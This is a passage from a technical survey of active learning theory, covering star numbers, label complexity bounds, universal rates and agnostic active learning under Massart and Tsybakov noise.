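Learning an interval therefore has two stages. The learner first has to find the interval, which takes labels on about 1/r randomly chosen points. It then locates the ends more precisely, and the number of labels this takes grows only with log(1/ε). A learner that starts with one positive example can skip the first stage and locate both ends by binary search. Active learning saves little on an interval only when almost all the labels are spent finding it.

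### The star number

The splitting index depends on the distribution and on which rules lie near the true one. A simpler measure, which Hanneke and Yang named the star number, s, describes what a class allows in the worst case. It is the largest number of points x₁, …, xₛ for which the class contains a central rule h₀ and rules h₁, …, hₛ such that, among these points, hᵢ differs from h₀ only on xᵢ. If such sets exist in every size, s is infinite. The name comes from picturing h₀ at the centre, with a spoke to each of the other rules. If h₀ is the true rule, querying xᵢ rules out only hᵢ among them.

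Thresholds have s = 2, with one point just below the cut-off and one just above. Here s cannot be larger because at least two of any three points lie on the same side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off past the farther one also changes the label of the nearer one. Intervals have infinite s because a tiny interval can contain any one of arbitrarily many points and none of the others. Halfspaces in two or more dimensions also have infinite s, by the circle construction, as do rectangles.

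Requiring a minimum width makes the star number s of intervals finite. If the examples lie between 0 and 1 and every interval has width at least w, Hanneke and Yang show that s is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. For w = 0.1, s is between 20 and 22. Points slightly more than w/2 apart form a star because an interval of width w centred on one point misses its neighbours.

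The star number s is never smaller than the VC dimension d, because a class that can label d points in every possible way can label them all 0 or make any one of them the only 1. But s can be infinite even when d is one, as in the class of rules that label at most one point 1, since no such rule can label two points 1. This class is very simple by the standards of passive learning, yet active learning barely reduces the number of labels needed to learn it.

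### All or nothing

Hanneke and Yang's main result for the realizable case bounds the label complexity over all distributions. Up to constant factors, it is at least

max{min{s, 1/ε}, d, log(1/ε)}

for an infinite class, and at most

min{s, d/ε} · log(1/ε),

if ε is below 1/9 and δ below 1/3. As ε shrinks, the number of labels therefore grows like log(1/ε) for every distribution if s is finite. If s is infinite, then for every ε there is some distribution that requires on the order of 1/ε labels. No class falls in between, with a worst case that grows like √(1/ε), for example. Hanneke and Yang find that some kinds of label noise make the contrast between classes much weaker.

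The proof for intervals used only the fact that the class could change each point's label without changing the others. The same proof therefore gives the lower bound when the t points on the line are replaced by any star.

The upper bound follows from the earlier result that CAL requests at most about c ln m of m labels on average if the version space compression set never has more than c examples. Because that set is as small as possible, for each example in it there is a rule that gets that example wrong and all the others right. The examples therefore form a star around the true rule, so c is at most s. For intervals of width at least 0.1, the bound is about 157 labels for a pool of 10,000, and it rises by about 51 for a pool ten times larger. Hanneke and Yang improve the bound and remove d and δ from it by choosing batches of order s examples so that each batch halves the disputed region.

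A finite star number helps only if it is well below 1/ε. When w = 0.001, s is about 2,000, so it gives no useful guarantee to a learner aiming for an error of 0.01, where 1/ε is 100. Active learning can still save labels for some classes with an infinite star number. Hanneke and Yang describe a class that can either label d particular points in every possible way or label one other point 1 and everything else 0. Up to logarithmic factors, an active learner needs only about d or 1/ε labels for this class, whichever is larger. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is on the order of 1,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for passive learning. Halfspaces and rectangles in many dimensions allow no such saving, because their worst-case label complexity is of order d/ε, again up to logarithmic factors.

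### Why the older measures agree in the worst case

The disagreement coefficient θ is large when the m points of a star have equal probability. Each outer rule is at distance 1/m from the central rule, but together the outer rules disagree with it on every point. The ratio of the probability of disagreement to the distance is therefore 1/(1/m) = m. Making m as large as s and ε allow gives min{s, 1/ε}, up to rounding.

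θ is at most s for every distribution. Suppose first that all the probability sits on at most s points. A rule within distance r of the truth can't be wrong on a point whose probability is more than r, so each disputed point has probability at most r. Together, the disputed points have probability at most sr, so θ is at most s. If there are more than s points, they can't form a star around the true rule, so some labels change only together with others. Hanneke and Yang show that one can then remove a point without making the disputed region smaller relative to r, either by deleting an undisputed point or by moving one point's probability to another. They repeat this until only s points are left, then extend the result to all distributions by approximating each with a large finite sample.

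When the supply of unlabelled examples is unlimited, the largest possible value of 1/ρ is also min{s, 1/ε}, rounded down. These measures can differ greatly on a particular dataset, but the same classes are hard by every measure in the worst case.

The same number s appears in the theory of teaching. Suppose a teacher who knows the true rule wants to reveal as few labels as possible from a sample of m examples while leaving no doubt about the rest. The teaching dimension is the number of labels needed in the worst case. Two are enough for a threshold, but the empty interval requires all m, because any example left out might be the only positive one. Hanneke and Yang prove that the teaching dimension of every class is the smaller of s and m. The teaching dimension also leads to a search method, which they credit to Hegedűs. The learner takes a majority vote among the surviving rules and requests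 the labels a teacher would reveal to establish the result. If the expert contradicts the vote on any of them, at least half of the surviving rules are wrong; otherwise, only one labelling of the sample remains. Each halving therefore takes at most s labels.

### Which distributions are hard?

Most classes of practical interest have an infinite star number, including simple ones such as intervals, rectangles and halfspaces in the plane. Richer classes that contain these are at least as hard. The dichotomy concerns the worst joint distribution of examples and labels, so it does not imply that active learning is rarely worthwhile. For intervals, the spread of the examples hardly matters, since any continuous distribution is hard when the true interval is tiny and none is hard when it is large.

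The number of labels needed to learn a separator through the origin depends heavily on how the examples are distributed. In three or more dimensions, these separators too have an infinite star number, as Dasgupta's circle of examples shows when it is raised one unit above the origin. Planes through the origin cut the raised circle exactly as lines with an offset cut the flat one, so some of these planes require about 1/ε labels. If the examples cover a sphere evenly instead, the same class needs only about d log(1/ε) labels.

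On the circle, active learning fails only when one label is rare, but for halfspaces in general it can also fail when the labels are balanced. Suppose half of all examples sit at a single point that is known to be negative, and the other half are spread equally over many points on a shallow arc that bulges towards it. If every point on the arc is positive, the two labels are perfectly balanced. Yet for each point on the arc, some line puts that point on the negative side and leaves the rest of the arc positive. With about 1/(2ε) points on the arc, the learner has to check nearly all of them. A problem is hard when the class allows many small exceptions, each of which the learner can detect only by querying that point's label.

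## Does more become possible if success need not be verified?

The lower bounds of order 1/ε apply to learners that must succeed for every rule in the class after a number of labels fixed in advance. A weaker requirement lets the number of labels needed to reach error ε depend on the unknown true rule, even if nobody can tell when the learner has reached that error.

In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman define two kinds of label complexity. Each is a number of labels S(ε, δ, h*) that may depend on the true rule h*. S is a verifiable label complexity if, after that many labels, the learner outputs a rule and an upper bound on the rule's error, and with probability at least 1 − δ this bound is correct and at most ε. S is a true label complexity if, with the same probability, the rule's error is at most ε, even if the learner outputs no bound.

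In passive learning, the two numbers are usually equal up to a constant factor. The same would hold in active learning if S could not depend on the true rule, because the learner could then tell when it had finished by counting its labels.

### An interval that may not exist

As shown above, finding an interval that holds a fraction w of the examples takes about 1/w random labels, and two binary searches then locate its ends. For δ = 0.05, the two searches together need at most 26 labels at ε = 0.001 and at most 46 at ε = 0.000001.

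The learner returns the empty interval until it finds a positive example. If the true interval is empty, this answer is correct before the learner requests any labels, so the true label complexity is zero. But the learner can't distinguish an empty interval from one it hasn't found yet. After n random labels, all negative, it can be 95% confident only that the true interval contains less than about 3/n of the examples. Lowering that bound to 0.001 takes 2,995 labels.

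*Activized Learning* describes a version with a fixed budget of n labels. The learner spends half of them on random examples and, if it finds a positive one, uses the rest for the binary searches. These are so efficient that nearly all the expected error comes from the chance of missing the interval altogether, which makes it about w(1 − w)^(n/2):

| Fraction w of examples in the interval | Expected error after 100 labels | After 1,000 labels | After 10,000 labels |
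|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00052 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0061 | 0.000066 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.00061 | 0.0000067 |
| Worst w for each budget | 0.0073 | 0.00074 | 0.000074 |

For any given interval, the error eventually falls exponentially, but it starts to do so later for narrower intervals. The error in the bottom row falls only in proportion to 1/n, because the worst-case interval gets narrower as the budget grows. A guarantee that covers all intervals at once can be no better than the bottom row.

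### Savings in the limit

Intervals are one case of a general result. Balcan and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension, every distribution of examples and every passive learner, some active learner has a true label complexity that grows more slowly than the passive learner's as ε shrinks. The only exceptions are true rules that the passive learner already finds with a bounded number of labels. It follows that the number of labels multiplied by ε tends to zero for every true rule, so a lower bound of order 1/ε can't hold for any single rule as ε shrinks.

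The saving is often exponential. Balcan and colleagues show this for unions of k intervals under any distribution, for decision trees with axis-parallel splits under a uniform distribution on a cube, and for linear separators with an offset under a uniform distribution on a sphere. Each of these classes contains rules with a verifiable label complexity of order 1/ε. For the separators, the constant depends on the fraction λ of examples on the smaller side, because the disagreement coefficient in k dimensions can be of order √k/λ.

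The proofs of exponential savings divide the class into parts that are easy to learn separately. For intervals, one part contains only the empty interval and the other contains the rest. Since the learner doesn't know which part contains the correct rule, it runs a separate procedure for each, giving the i-th part a share of the labels proportional to 1/i². It then compares the resulting rules in pairs, using labels of examples on which the two disagree, and returns the rule that does best in its worst comparison.

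The cost of this method is easiest to see when the rules in a class form a list h₁, h₂, and so on. Each part then contains one rule, and

2i²⌈72 ln(4i/δ)⌉

labels are enough to find the i-th rule, however small ε is. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 632 labels for the first rule on the list and 1.6 billion for the thousandth.

Finite VC dimension alone doesn't guarantee an exponential saving. Balcan and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension one in which the examples are the nodes of an infinite tree. The true rule assigns label 1 to the nodes along a single path down from the root and 0 to all others. At each level, the learner must find the one positive node among many siblings. For some choices of sibling counts and node probabilities, it needs on the order of 1/√ε labels for arbitrarily small ε, and other choices bring the requirement as close to 1/ε as desired. Lines in the plane and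 rectangles can behave the same way, but only under distributions that Balcan and colleagues regard as contrived.

### Turning a passive learner into an active one

The general method of Balcan and colleagues depends on knowing the distribution of the examples. Hanneke removed this requirement in *Activized Learning* with a procedure that labels a large sample, inferring most of the labels, and passes it to any passive learner the user chooses.

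CAL infers a label only if all surviving rules agree on it, and they almost never do when the true interval is empty. Hanneke's procedure relaxes this condition. It picks a random example x₁ from the disputed region and divides the surviving rules into those that label x₁ 0 and those that label it 1. When CAL fails, rules arbitrarily close to the truth typically still disagree about x₁, so each group contains some of these rules. If all the rules in one group agree on another example x, they are therefore almost certainly right. The learner has to request the label of x only if both groups are divided about x, that is, if the surviving rules can label the pair x₁ and x in all four ways.

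Suppose the first 1,000 random examples are all labeled 0. If one of them lies between x₁ and x, no surviving interval can contain both points. Every surviving rule that assigns 1 to x₁ must then assign 0 to x, so the learner infers that x is labeled 0. If the examples are evenly spread, at least one of the 1,000 lies between two random examples about 99.8% of the time, so the learner requests hardly any more labels. An unlucky choice of x₁ could mislead the learner, so the procedure draws many examples to serve as x₁ and takes a majority vote.

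Richer classes may require more than one splitting example. The procedure therefore draws random sets of k − 1 examples that the surviving rules shatter, meaning that the rules can label them in every possible way. It uses unlabelled data to estimate the probability that the rules still shatter such a set after x is added, and requests the label of x if this probability is at least one half. The right k depends on the true rule, so the procedure tries every value from 1 to d + 1. It trains the passive learner on each resulting sample and uses the last third of its labels to choose among the d + 1 learned rules.

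Hanneke proves that this procedure improves every passive learner for every class of finite VC dimension, even when the distribution is unknown. As the target error ε shrinks, the number of labels the procedure needs grows more slowly than the passive learner's for every true rule and distribution, unless the passive learner already needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels or never reaches the target error.

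Unlike CAL, however, this procedure may infer some labels incorrectly. If the true interval is narrow and the first 1,000 labels missed it, the procedure will probably infer 0 for examples inside it. Such mistakes become rare once the budget is large enough, but how large it must be again depends on the true rule.

### Four rates of learning

A class has a uniform rate R(n) if some learner's expected error after n labels is at most C · R(cn), with the same constants C and c for every distribution of labelled examples. For a universal rate, the constants may depend on the distribution, and so on the true rule. The uniform rate for intervals is 1/n and the universal rate is e^(−n). Wang and Dughmi's finding that intervals stay hard even for a learner that makes up its own examples is about the uniform rate.

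Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), prove that in the realizable case every class has one of four universal rates. Which one it has depends on whether the class contains certain infinite trees. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) had already classified passive learning in a similar way, with three rates:

| Infinite trees in the class | Active learning | Passive learning | Example |
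|---|---|---|---|
| No Littlestone tree | arbitrarily fast | e^(−n) | thresholds on the whole numbers |
| Littlestone tree, no star tree | e^(−n) | 1/n | intervals on the real line |
| Star tree, no VCL tree | faster than 1/n, but possibly by as little as one likes | 1/n | halfspaces in the plane |
| VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | all possible rules |

**Littlestone trees.** Each node of a Littlestone tree holds one example, and each of its two possible labels leads to another node. Every sequence of labels down the tree must fit some rule in the class. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree because there is always another point between the highest 0 and the lowest 1. Thresholds on the whole numbers do not, because once both labels have appeared on a branch, only finitely many cut-offs remain and the branch must end. The learner can therefore find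 any given cut-off with a fixed number of labels. After that, it can be wrong only about numbers missing from its pool, so it can make its error fall at any rate by enlarging the pool quickly enough.

**Star trees.** Each node at level n of a star tree holds n labelled points. Each branch from a node changes the label of exactly one of its points, and some rule must fit all the choices along a path. At each level, the learner must therefore search for a single exception among more candidates than before. Intervals have an infinite star number but no infinite star tree. Once a branch makes one point positive, only intervals containing that point remain. Learning these amounts to finding two thresholds, which together have a star number of four, so the later levels can't keep growing.

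Halfspaces in the plane have an infinite star tree. A line can cut off any one of several points on a convex curve and still have room to move slightly, so a larger set of points can be placed on a shallow arc near the line and the construction repeated. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the rate can be close to 1/n by choosing a random path down such a tree and spreading the probability along it so that, for infinitely many budgets, the learner is likely to miss the exception at some level. The same class still has exponential savings when the data are spread evenly over a sphere.

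A **VCL (Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone) tree** also has larger nodes at each level, but with a branch for every possible labelling of a node's points. The class must therefore shatter larger and larger sets along every path. According to Hanneke and colleagues, active learning brings no improvement only when the class has an infinite VCL tree. A class of finite VC dimension can't have one, so its universal rate under active learning is always faster than 1/n.

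### Replacing labels with unlabelled examples

The fourfold classification assumes that the learner decides in advance how many unlabelled examples to inspect. If it can instead continue until it finds the examples it needs, halfspaces become much easier. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves that on the order of

d log³ d · log(d/(εδ))

labels are enough for halfspaces of VC dimension d under every distribution that gives some probability to every region of space and none to any single hyperplane. The bound doesn't depend on the true rule, so the learner also knows when it has succeeded.

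This is consistent with the hard example of points on a circle, because that distribution has no points elsewhere in the plane. If the examples instead form a Gaussian cloud and a line cuts off a small part of it, most examples lie on the larger side, but those far enough from the centre fall on the smaller side almost half the time. The learner would therefore soon see both labels by querying a few very distant examples. These are so rare that, for some halfspaces, the learner has to inspect a number of unlabelled examples that grows roughly exponentially with 1/ε to find them.

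*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of labels that falls only slowly as the pool grows. With a pool of m Gaussian examples in k dimensions, a learner needs at least about k/(p log m) labels to learn a halfspace whose smaller side holds a fraction p of the examples, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. For k = 10 and p = 0.001, the bound is about 720 labels with a pool of a million examples and 360 with a pool of a trillion.

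No pool size is large enough for every distribution. Sharma shows that in three or more dimensions, for every limit on the number of unlabelled examples, there is a smooth distribution, positive everywhere, for which learning even separators through the origin requires at least 1/(10ε) labels. In November 2026, Sharma listed as an open question whether the exponential rate can still hold for one fixed distribution if the pool grows only polynomially with the number of labels.

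### Is an uncertified rule useful?

A guarantee with a constant that depends on the true rule may not take effect within a realistic label budget. If an interval holds one example in 100,000, a learner with 10,000 labels will probably return the empty interval, and there is no way to tell from those labels how many more it would need. Someone who has to certify that a system's error is below ε therefore needs a verifiable bound, especially if the rare mistakes are the ones that do serious harm.

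Hanneke replies in *Activized Learning* that true label complexity is meant for designing algorithms, not for predicting how many labels a particular application will need. If one algorithm needs fewer labels than another for every rule and distribution, it is the better choice even if nobody can measure the gain. The asymptotic theorems don't quite show this, since an algorithm that needs fewer labels for very small ε may still do worse with the number of labels a user has. One safeguard is to run a passive learner alongside the active one. Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm for the third case gives a fifth of its labels to a passive learner, so its error falls at least as fast as 1/n even if active selection doesn't help.

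A user can also test the finished rule separately. If it correctly labels 2,995 fresh random examples, the user can be 95% confident that its error is below 0.001, however the learner found it and however rich the class is. Such a test needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while passive learning needs d/ε. For a class with d = 100, an active learner that quickly found a nearly perfect rule would still save most of the labels, even counting those used in the test. For intervals, where d is 2, the test could use as many labels as passive learning.

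## How much can selection save when no available rule fits the labels?

The savings described so far depend on some rule in the class getting every label right. In the agnostic setting, even the best rule is wrong on a fraction ν of examples, so the learner can't discard a rule for a single mistake. It has to compare error rates instead, and the labels needed to estimate them limit how many labels any choice of examples can save.

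### Two rules and a nearly fair coin

A simple example is a class of two rules that disagree in one region and agree everywhere else. Outside the region, the labels always match both rules, so the learner gains nothing by requesting them. Inside it, each label is an almost fair coin flip that slightly favours one rule, and the learner has to find out which.

Let p be the probability of the region, and let each label in it match the better rule with probability 1/2 + γ. The better rule has error p(1/2 − γ), which must equal ν, and the other rule's error is higher by 2γp. If this difference is a hair more than ε, choosing the wrong rule counts as failure. Ignoring the hair,

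p = 2ν + ε and γ = ε/(4ν + 2ε).

For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the region holds 21% of all examples, and a label in it matches the better rule 52.4% of the time. After n labels from the region, the observed share of matches fluctuates by about 1/(2√n). The learner can tell which rule is better only when this fluctuation is smaller than γ, here the 2.4 percentage points above one half, which takes on the order of (ν/ε)² labels. In this example, choosing the rule that matches most of about 1,200 labels gives the right answer 95% of the time. Choosing examples carefully within the region doesn't help, since every label there is equally weak evidence. A passive learner draws an example from the region only 21% of the time, so it needs about 5,700 labels here and on the order of ν/ε² in general.

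Kääriäinen proved the lower bound of order ν²/ε² in 2006. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, credit the version for richer classes, dν²/ε², to that work and to a 2009 paper by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford. The factor d appears if the region consists of d points that the class can label in every possible way. Each point then has its own coin, and flips at one point give no information about the others. Picking the wrong label at a constant fraction of the points gives excess error of order ε, so most points need about (ν/ε)² labels each.

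Ignoring constants, for d = 1,000, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100,000 labels and the passive benchmark dν/ε² is 1,000,000. To leading order, selection can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/ν, however small ε is. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies both numbers by a hundred, whereas a binary search with perfect labels would need only three or four more labels.

### Discarding rules more cautiously

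Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford introduced A² (short for "agnostic active") in *Agnostic Active Learning* (2006). Like CAL, it requests labels only for examples on which the surviving rules disagree. It uses these labels to calculate a range for each rule that very probably contains the rule's true error, and it drops a rule only if its whole range lies above another rule's. If one rule's range is 8% to 12%, for instance, A² drops a rule with a range of 13% to 17% but keeps one with a range of 11% to 15%. The best rule therefore survives with high probability, even though it makes mistakes. According to Hanneke, A² never does significantly worse than a passive learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on its sample.

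It can also do far better. Price and Zhou report that for thresholds, A² needs only about log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller factors, as long as ε is more than 16ν. For separators through the centre of an evenly covered sphere, it needs about d² log(1/ε) labels if ε is more than √d · ν. Neither result conflicts with the lower bound, because dν²/ε² is below one in both cases. On problems like these, the error falls exponentially as labels are added, until it is within some multiple of ν. After that, halving the excess error takes roughly four times as many labels.

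Keeping an error range for every rule is impractical in a large class. In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni showed that comparing two rules at a time is enough. For each new example, their algorithm finds the best rule that labels it 1 and the best rule that labels it 0. If one rule makes many more mistakes than the other on the data so far, the algorithm uses the better rule's label. Otherwise, the expert labels the example.

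Some labels in the resulting sample are inferred and may be wrong, and the rest come only from disputed examples. The comparison between the two rules is still sound because both must match every inferred label. A wrong inferred label therefore lowers both rules' measured errors by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between them.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) took another approach, importance weighting. The learner requests each label with a probability that depends on how much the surviving rules differ on the example, and weights the label by one divided by that probability. Suppose a learner always requests labels for 200 examples on which the rules differ widely, and requests a label for each of another 800 with probability 0.1, counting each of those labels ten times. It requests about 280 labels, and every rule's weighted error on the 1,000 examples is still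 correct on average. The disadvantage is extra variance, since one label with weight ten shifts the estimate as much as ten ordinary ones. The method also works when predictions are numbers and the learner minimises a loss other than the number of mistakes.

### How the disagreement coefficient can cancel the gain

All three methods concentrate their requests on disputed examples, so the guarantees for them depend on how large the disputed region is. Two rules that are each wrong on a fraction ν of examples may disagree on up to 2ν of them. By the definition of the disagreement coefficient θ, rules this close to the best one can dispute a region of probability up to about p = 2θν between them. Inside the region, the learner faces an ordinary agnostic problem in which the best rule has error up to ν/p and the target is ε/p. The passive benchmark for that problem is

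d(ν/p)/(ε/p)² = dνp/ε² = 2θdν²/ε²,

which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order θ. In the bound that *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) takes from Hanneke's 2014 survey, the corresponding factor is θ(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)). When θ reaches 1/(2ν), the disputed region may cover everything, and the formula gives the passive benchmark again.

This happens in ordinary problems, such as learning a separator through the centre of a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, with evenly spread examples and ν = 0.1. Rules that differ from the best one on up to 20% of examples may tilt by up to 36 degrees in any direction, so together they disagree on every example within about 0.59 of the best boundary. Over 99% of the surface lies within 0.1 of that boundary, so the learner would have to request labels for nearly every example. The guarantee would be of order 1,000,000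 labels, while the lower bound is only 100,000. More selective methods, such as Zhang and Chaudhuri's, replace θ with a smaller quantity, but some factor of this kind remained in every general bound for almost two decades.

### A saving for every class

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed the factor altogether. For every class of finite VC dimension, the leading term of the optimal label complexity is of order

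ν²(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

This is the passive benchmark multiplied by ν, and it matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example with d = 1,000, on the order of 100,000 labels therefore suffice for any class and any distribution of examples, provided the leading term dominates.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, describe the underlying strategy as "adaptively isolating variance regions". An example helps to compare two rules only if they disagree on it. So if no two surviving rules disagree on more than a fraction ρ of examples, the difference between their errors has low variance, and about dρ/ε² random labels are enough to estimate all such differences to within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number doesn't depend on the total size of the region where some rules disagree, which can be much larger than ρ. For example, if a thousand rules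 each label a different thousandth of the line positive and the rest negative, every example is disputed, but any two rules disagree on only 0.2% of examples.

The learner therefore needs to concentrate its labels only where two surviving rules differ a lot. Suppose a region of probability about ν contains these places, so that any two surviving rules disagree outside it on at most about ν² of all examples. The learner then needs about dν²/ε² random labels from outside the region. It also samples from the region alone, where it needs accuracy ε/ν, and this takes about d(ν/ε)² labels, the same number. Neither number depends on θ. Finding such a region is difficult because the learner doesn't know the best rule, so it has to build up the region adaptively as labels arrive.

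Hanneke and colleagues used a similar strategy in passive learning. Their algorithm divides the examples into regions with different noise levels and chooses a rule that meets a separate error limit in each region. They used it to close a twenty-year-old logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds for Tsybakov noise.

Selection helps every class when the labels are imperfect, even though it saves almost nothing for intervals and halfspaces in the worst case when the labels are perfect. In that worst case, the learner uses its labels to search for small exceptions, and it can't narrow that search. When the labels are imperfect and the target is strict, it uses most of its labels to compare rules whose error rates are nearly equal, so it can save labels by concentrating on the examples where those rules disagree.

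### When the search for exceptions dominates

Hanneke's result describes the term that dominates when ν stays fixed and ε becomes small. The learner must still search for exceptions. A learner that must handle any best-in-class error up to ν must also handle zero error, so the lower bounds for the realizable case still apply. For halfspaces in many dimensions, this lower bound is about d/ε, which is larger than dν²/ε² whenever ε is larger than ν².

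The table compares this minimum with Mathiasen and colleagues' passive benchmark for such a class, with d = 10 and ε = 0.001. It omits constants, logarithms and δ.

| Best-in-class error ν | Passive labels | Lower bound for active learning | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,010,000 | 900,000 | 3-fold |
| 0.1 | 1,010,000 | 100,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.03 | 310,000 | 10,000 | 31-fold |
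| 0.01 | 110,000 | 10,000 | 11-fold |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2-fold |

For these classes, the possible saving in the worst case is largest when ν is near √ε, about 0.03 here. Most of the labels go to the coin-flip problem when ν is much larger, and to looking for exceptions when it is much smaller. For classes with a small star number, the search for exceptions takes few labels, so the possible saving keeps growing as ν falls.

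### Competing with the best learner for the data at hand

These bounds are for the worst case over all distributions of examples, but a user has only one distribution, and a learner specialised to it might need far fewer labels. Price and Zhou therefore compare their algorithm with the best one for the same class and distribution. If some learner can succeed with m* labels, their algorithm needs at most about m* log|H|, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The comparison allows constant-factor changes in ν and ε. For large or infinite classes, a finite set of rules that comes within ν of every rule can replace H in the logarithm.

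One of their constructions has 1,024 rules and perfect labels. Each rule assigns the label 1 to a different one of 1,024 examples and 0 to the rest. The labels of ten further examples give the rule's number in binary, so those ten labels are enough to identify it. But the rules disagree on all 1,034 examples, so a disagreement-based learner does not favor those ten and samples almost uniformly for its first requests, on the order of 100 of them.

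Price and Zhou's algorithm gives each rule a weight and lowers it by about 1% whenever the rule gets a label wrong, so a single error doesn't eliminate a rule. It chooses the next example to label at random from many on which the rules are divided, which limits the harm that a fraction ν of bad labels can do. Requesting the example on which the weighted rules are most evenly split would make sense with perfect labels, but in the agnostic setting that example could be one with a misleading label.

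A subtler problem is that the best rule can temporarily lose weight. Suppose rule A has 90% of the weight, rule B has nearly all the rest, and rule C has one part in a million. C is the best rule, with one mistake on eight examples. A and B disagree only on the last four examples, so the learner requests those labels. A is right on all four and C is wrong on one, so C loses weight relative to A. The requests are still useful because they eliminate B, and the learner then requests labels for the remaining examples on which A and C disagree. To guarantee progress in such cases, the algorithm halves the influence of any dense cluster of similar rules when it selects examples. It also measures the best rule's weight relative to the rules outside that cluster.

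The factor log|H| is hard to avoid. Price and Zhou prove that, for some constant c > 0, it is NP-hard to find a query strategy within a factor of c log|H| of the optimum for every problem, even with perfect labels. Their proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible.

Their guarantee holds only if the learner knows the distribution of examples and can request the label of any example, and if ε is at least a constant multiple of ν. It therefore covers the stage in which exponential savings are still possible, but not the later stage, in which the ν²/ε² term dominates. Hanneke's theorem applies to that later stage, but only for the worst distribution.

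### Perfect labels and the wrong class

Labels can look as random as the coin flips in the lower bound even when the expert is always right. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that two rules are enough for a lower bound of this kind even without noise, when every example has one correct label but neither rule gets them all right. Suppose the two rules disagree on many millions of distinct examples. The correct label matches one rule on 52.4% of them and the other on the rest, with no pattern the learner could exploit. Each new label then looks like a biased coin flip, and asking about the same example twice reveals nothing new. The learner again needs about 1,200 labels to tell which rule is better. More careful experts would not reduce this number, but adding a better rule to the class might.

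The argument depends on a practically endless supply of disputed examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study what happens when the supply is limited. They define the diameter K of a class as the largest number of distinct examples on which two of its rules differ. If the class contains only two rules, an active learner can request the label of every example on which they differ and find out which rule is better with at most K labels, however small ε is.

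A passive learner needs on the order of K^(1/3)/ε labels. Ben-David and colleagues' learner reaches this number by picking the rule with the fewest mistakes on its sample and memorising the labels it has seen. When an example comes up again, the learner gives the memorised label instead of the rule's prediction.

The cube root comes from a balance between two effects. Suppose the K disputed examples are equally likely and have total probability q. Of n random labels, about nq fall on them, so the learner cannot detect a bias smaller than about 1/√(nq). Choosing the wrong rule can then add about q/√(nq), or √(q/n), to its error. The learner has also memorised a fraction of about nq/K of the disputed examples, which reduces its error by about nq²/K. This reduction offsets the added error if q is large, and the added error is small if q is tiny, so the worst case is in between, at q = K^(2/3)/n,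 where both effects are about K^(1/3)/n.

For K = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the worst q is 1%. About 100 labels fall on the disputed examples, so a bias of 10% can go undetected and lead to an error of 0.001. An active learner would detect that bias with 1,000 labels. To reach an error of 0.00001, the passive learner would need on the order of 1,000,000 labels, while the active learner would still need at most 1,000.

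The two results therefore concern different ranges of K. With two rules and fixed labels, an active learner needs at most about K or (ν/ε)² labels, whichever is smaller. If K is a million and ν = 0.1, the limit on disputed examples matters only when ε is below about 0.0001. At ε = 0.01, the learner can compare the rules with far fewer than a million labels, and the problem is practically the same as with random noise. For thresholds on a line, K is infinite, so the limit never matters.

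A small diameter also does not guarantee that a larger class needs few labels. The class of rules that assign the label 1 to at most one example has K = 2, because any two of them differ on at most two examples. But its star number is infinite, so it needs about 1/ε labels in the worst case even when one of the rules is exactly right. Ben-David and colleagues left the label complexity of active learning with fixed labels in general classes for future work. They consider the question especially interesting because Hanneke's proof also depends on the diameter.

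## Which kinds of label noise leave large savings possible?

A best-in-class error of 25% can have different causes. The expert may have a 25% chance of answering wrongly on each example, even though the class contains the best possible rule. Or the expert may be consistent, but no rule in the class gets more than 75% of the answers right. The agnostic bounds depend only on this error, ν, so they are the same in both cases. But random mistakes of this kind are far less harmful to an active learner than a class that lacks the best possible rule.

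If the expert errs at random a quarter of the time, the best possible rule is wrong on 25% of the labels in the region where it disagrees with another rule, and the other rule is wrong on 75%. If their overall errors differ by ε = 0.01, the two rules therefore disagree on only 2% of examples. A majority of nine labels from that region picks the better rule with 95% probability. In the coin-flip problem behind the agnostic lower bound, the same choice takes about 7,000 labels when ν = 0.25.

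That problem can arise when the class lacks the right rule, but also when the class contains it and the expert's answers are nearly coin flips on half of the examples. Large savings therefore depend both on whether the class contains the right rule and on how many of the expert's answers are nearly coin flips.

### Massart and Tsybakov noise

Let q(x) be the probability that the expert labels example x 1. The best possible rule gives each example its more probable label, so it predicts 1 when q(x) is at least 1/2. Massart noise with flip rate η, where η is below 1/2, means that this rule is in the class and that, for every example,

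|q(x) − 1/2| ≥ 1/2 − η.

With η = 0.25, every q(x) is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. The flip rate may vary across examples but never exceeds η.

Hanneke and colleagues point out that blurry images and ambiguous text are much harder to label than other examples, which makes a fixed limit unrealistic. Tsybakov noise allows labels arbitrarily close to a coin flip, provided that they are rare. The best possible rule must again be in the class, and for some constant c and an exponent α between 0 and 1,

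P(|q(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ c · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

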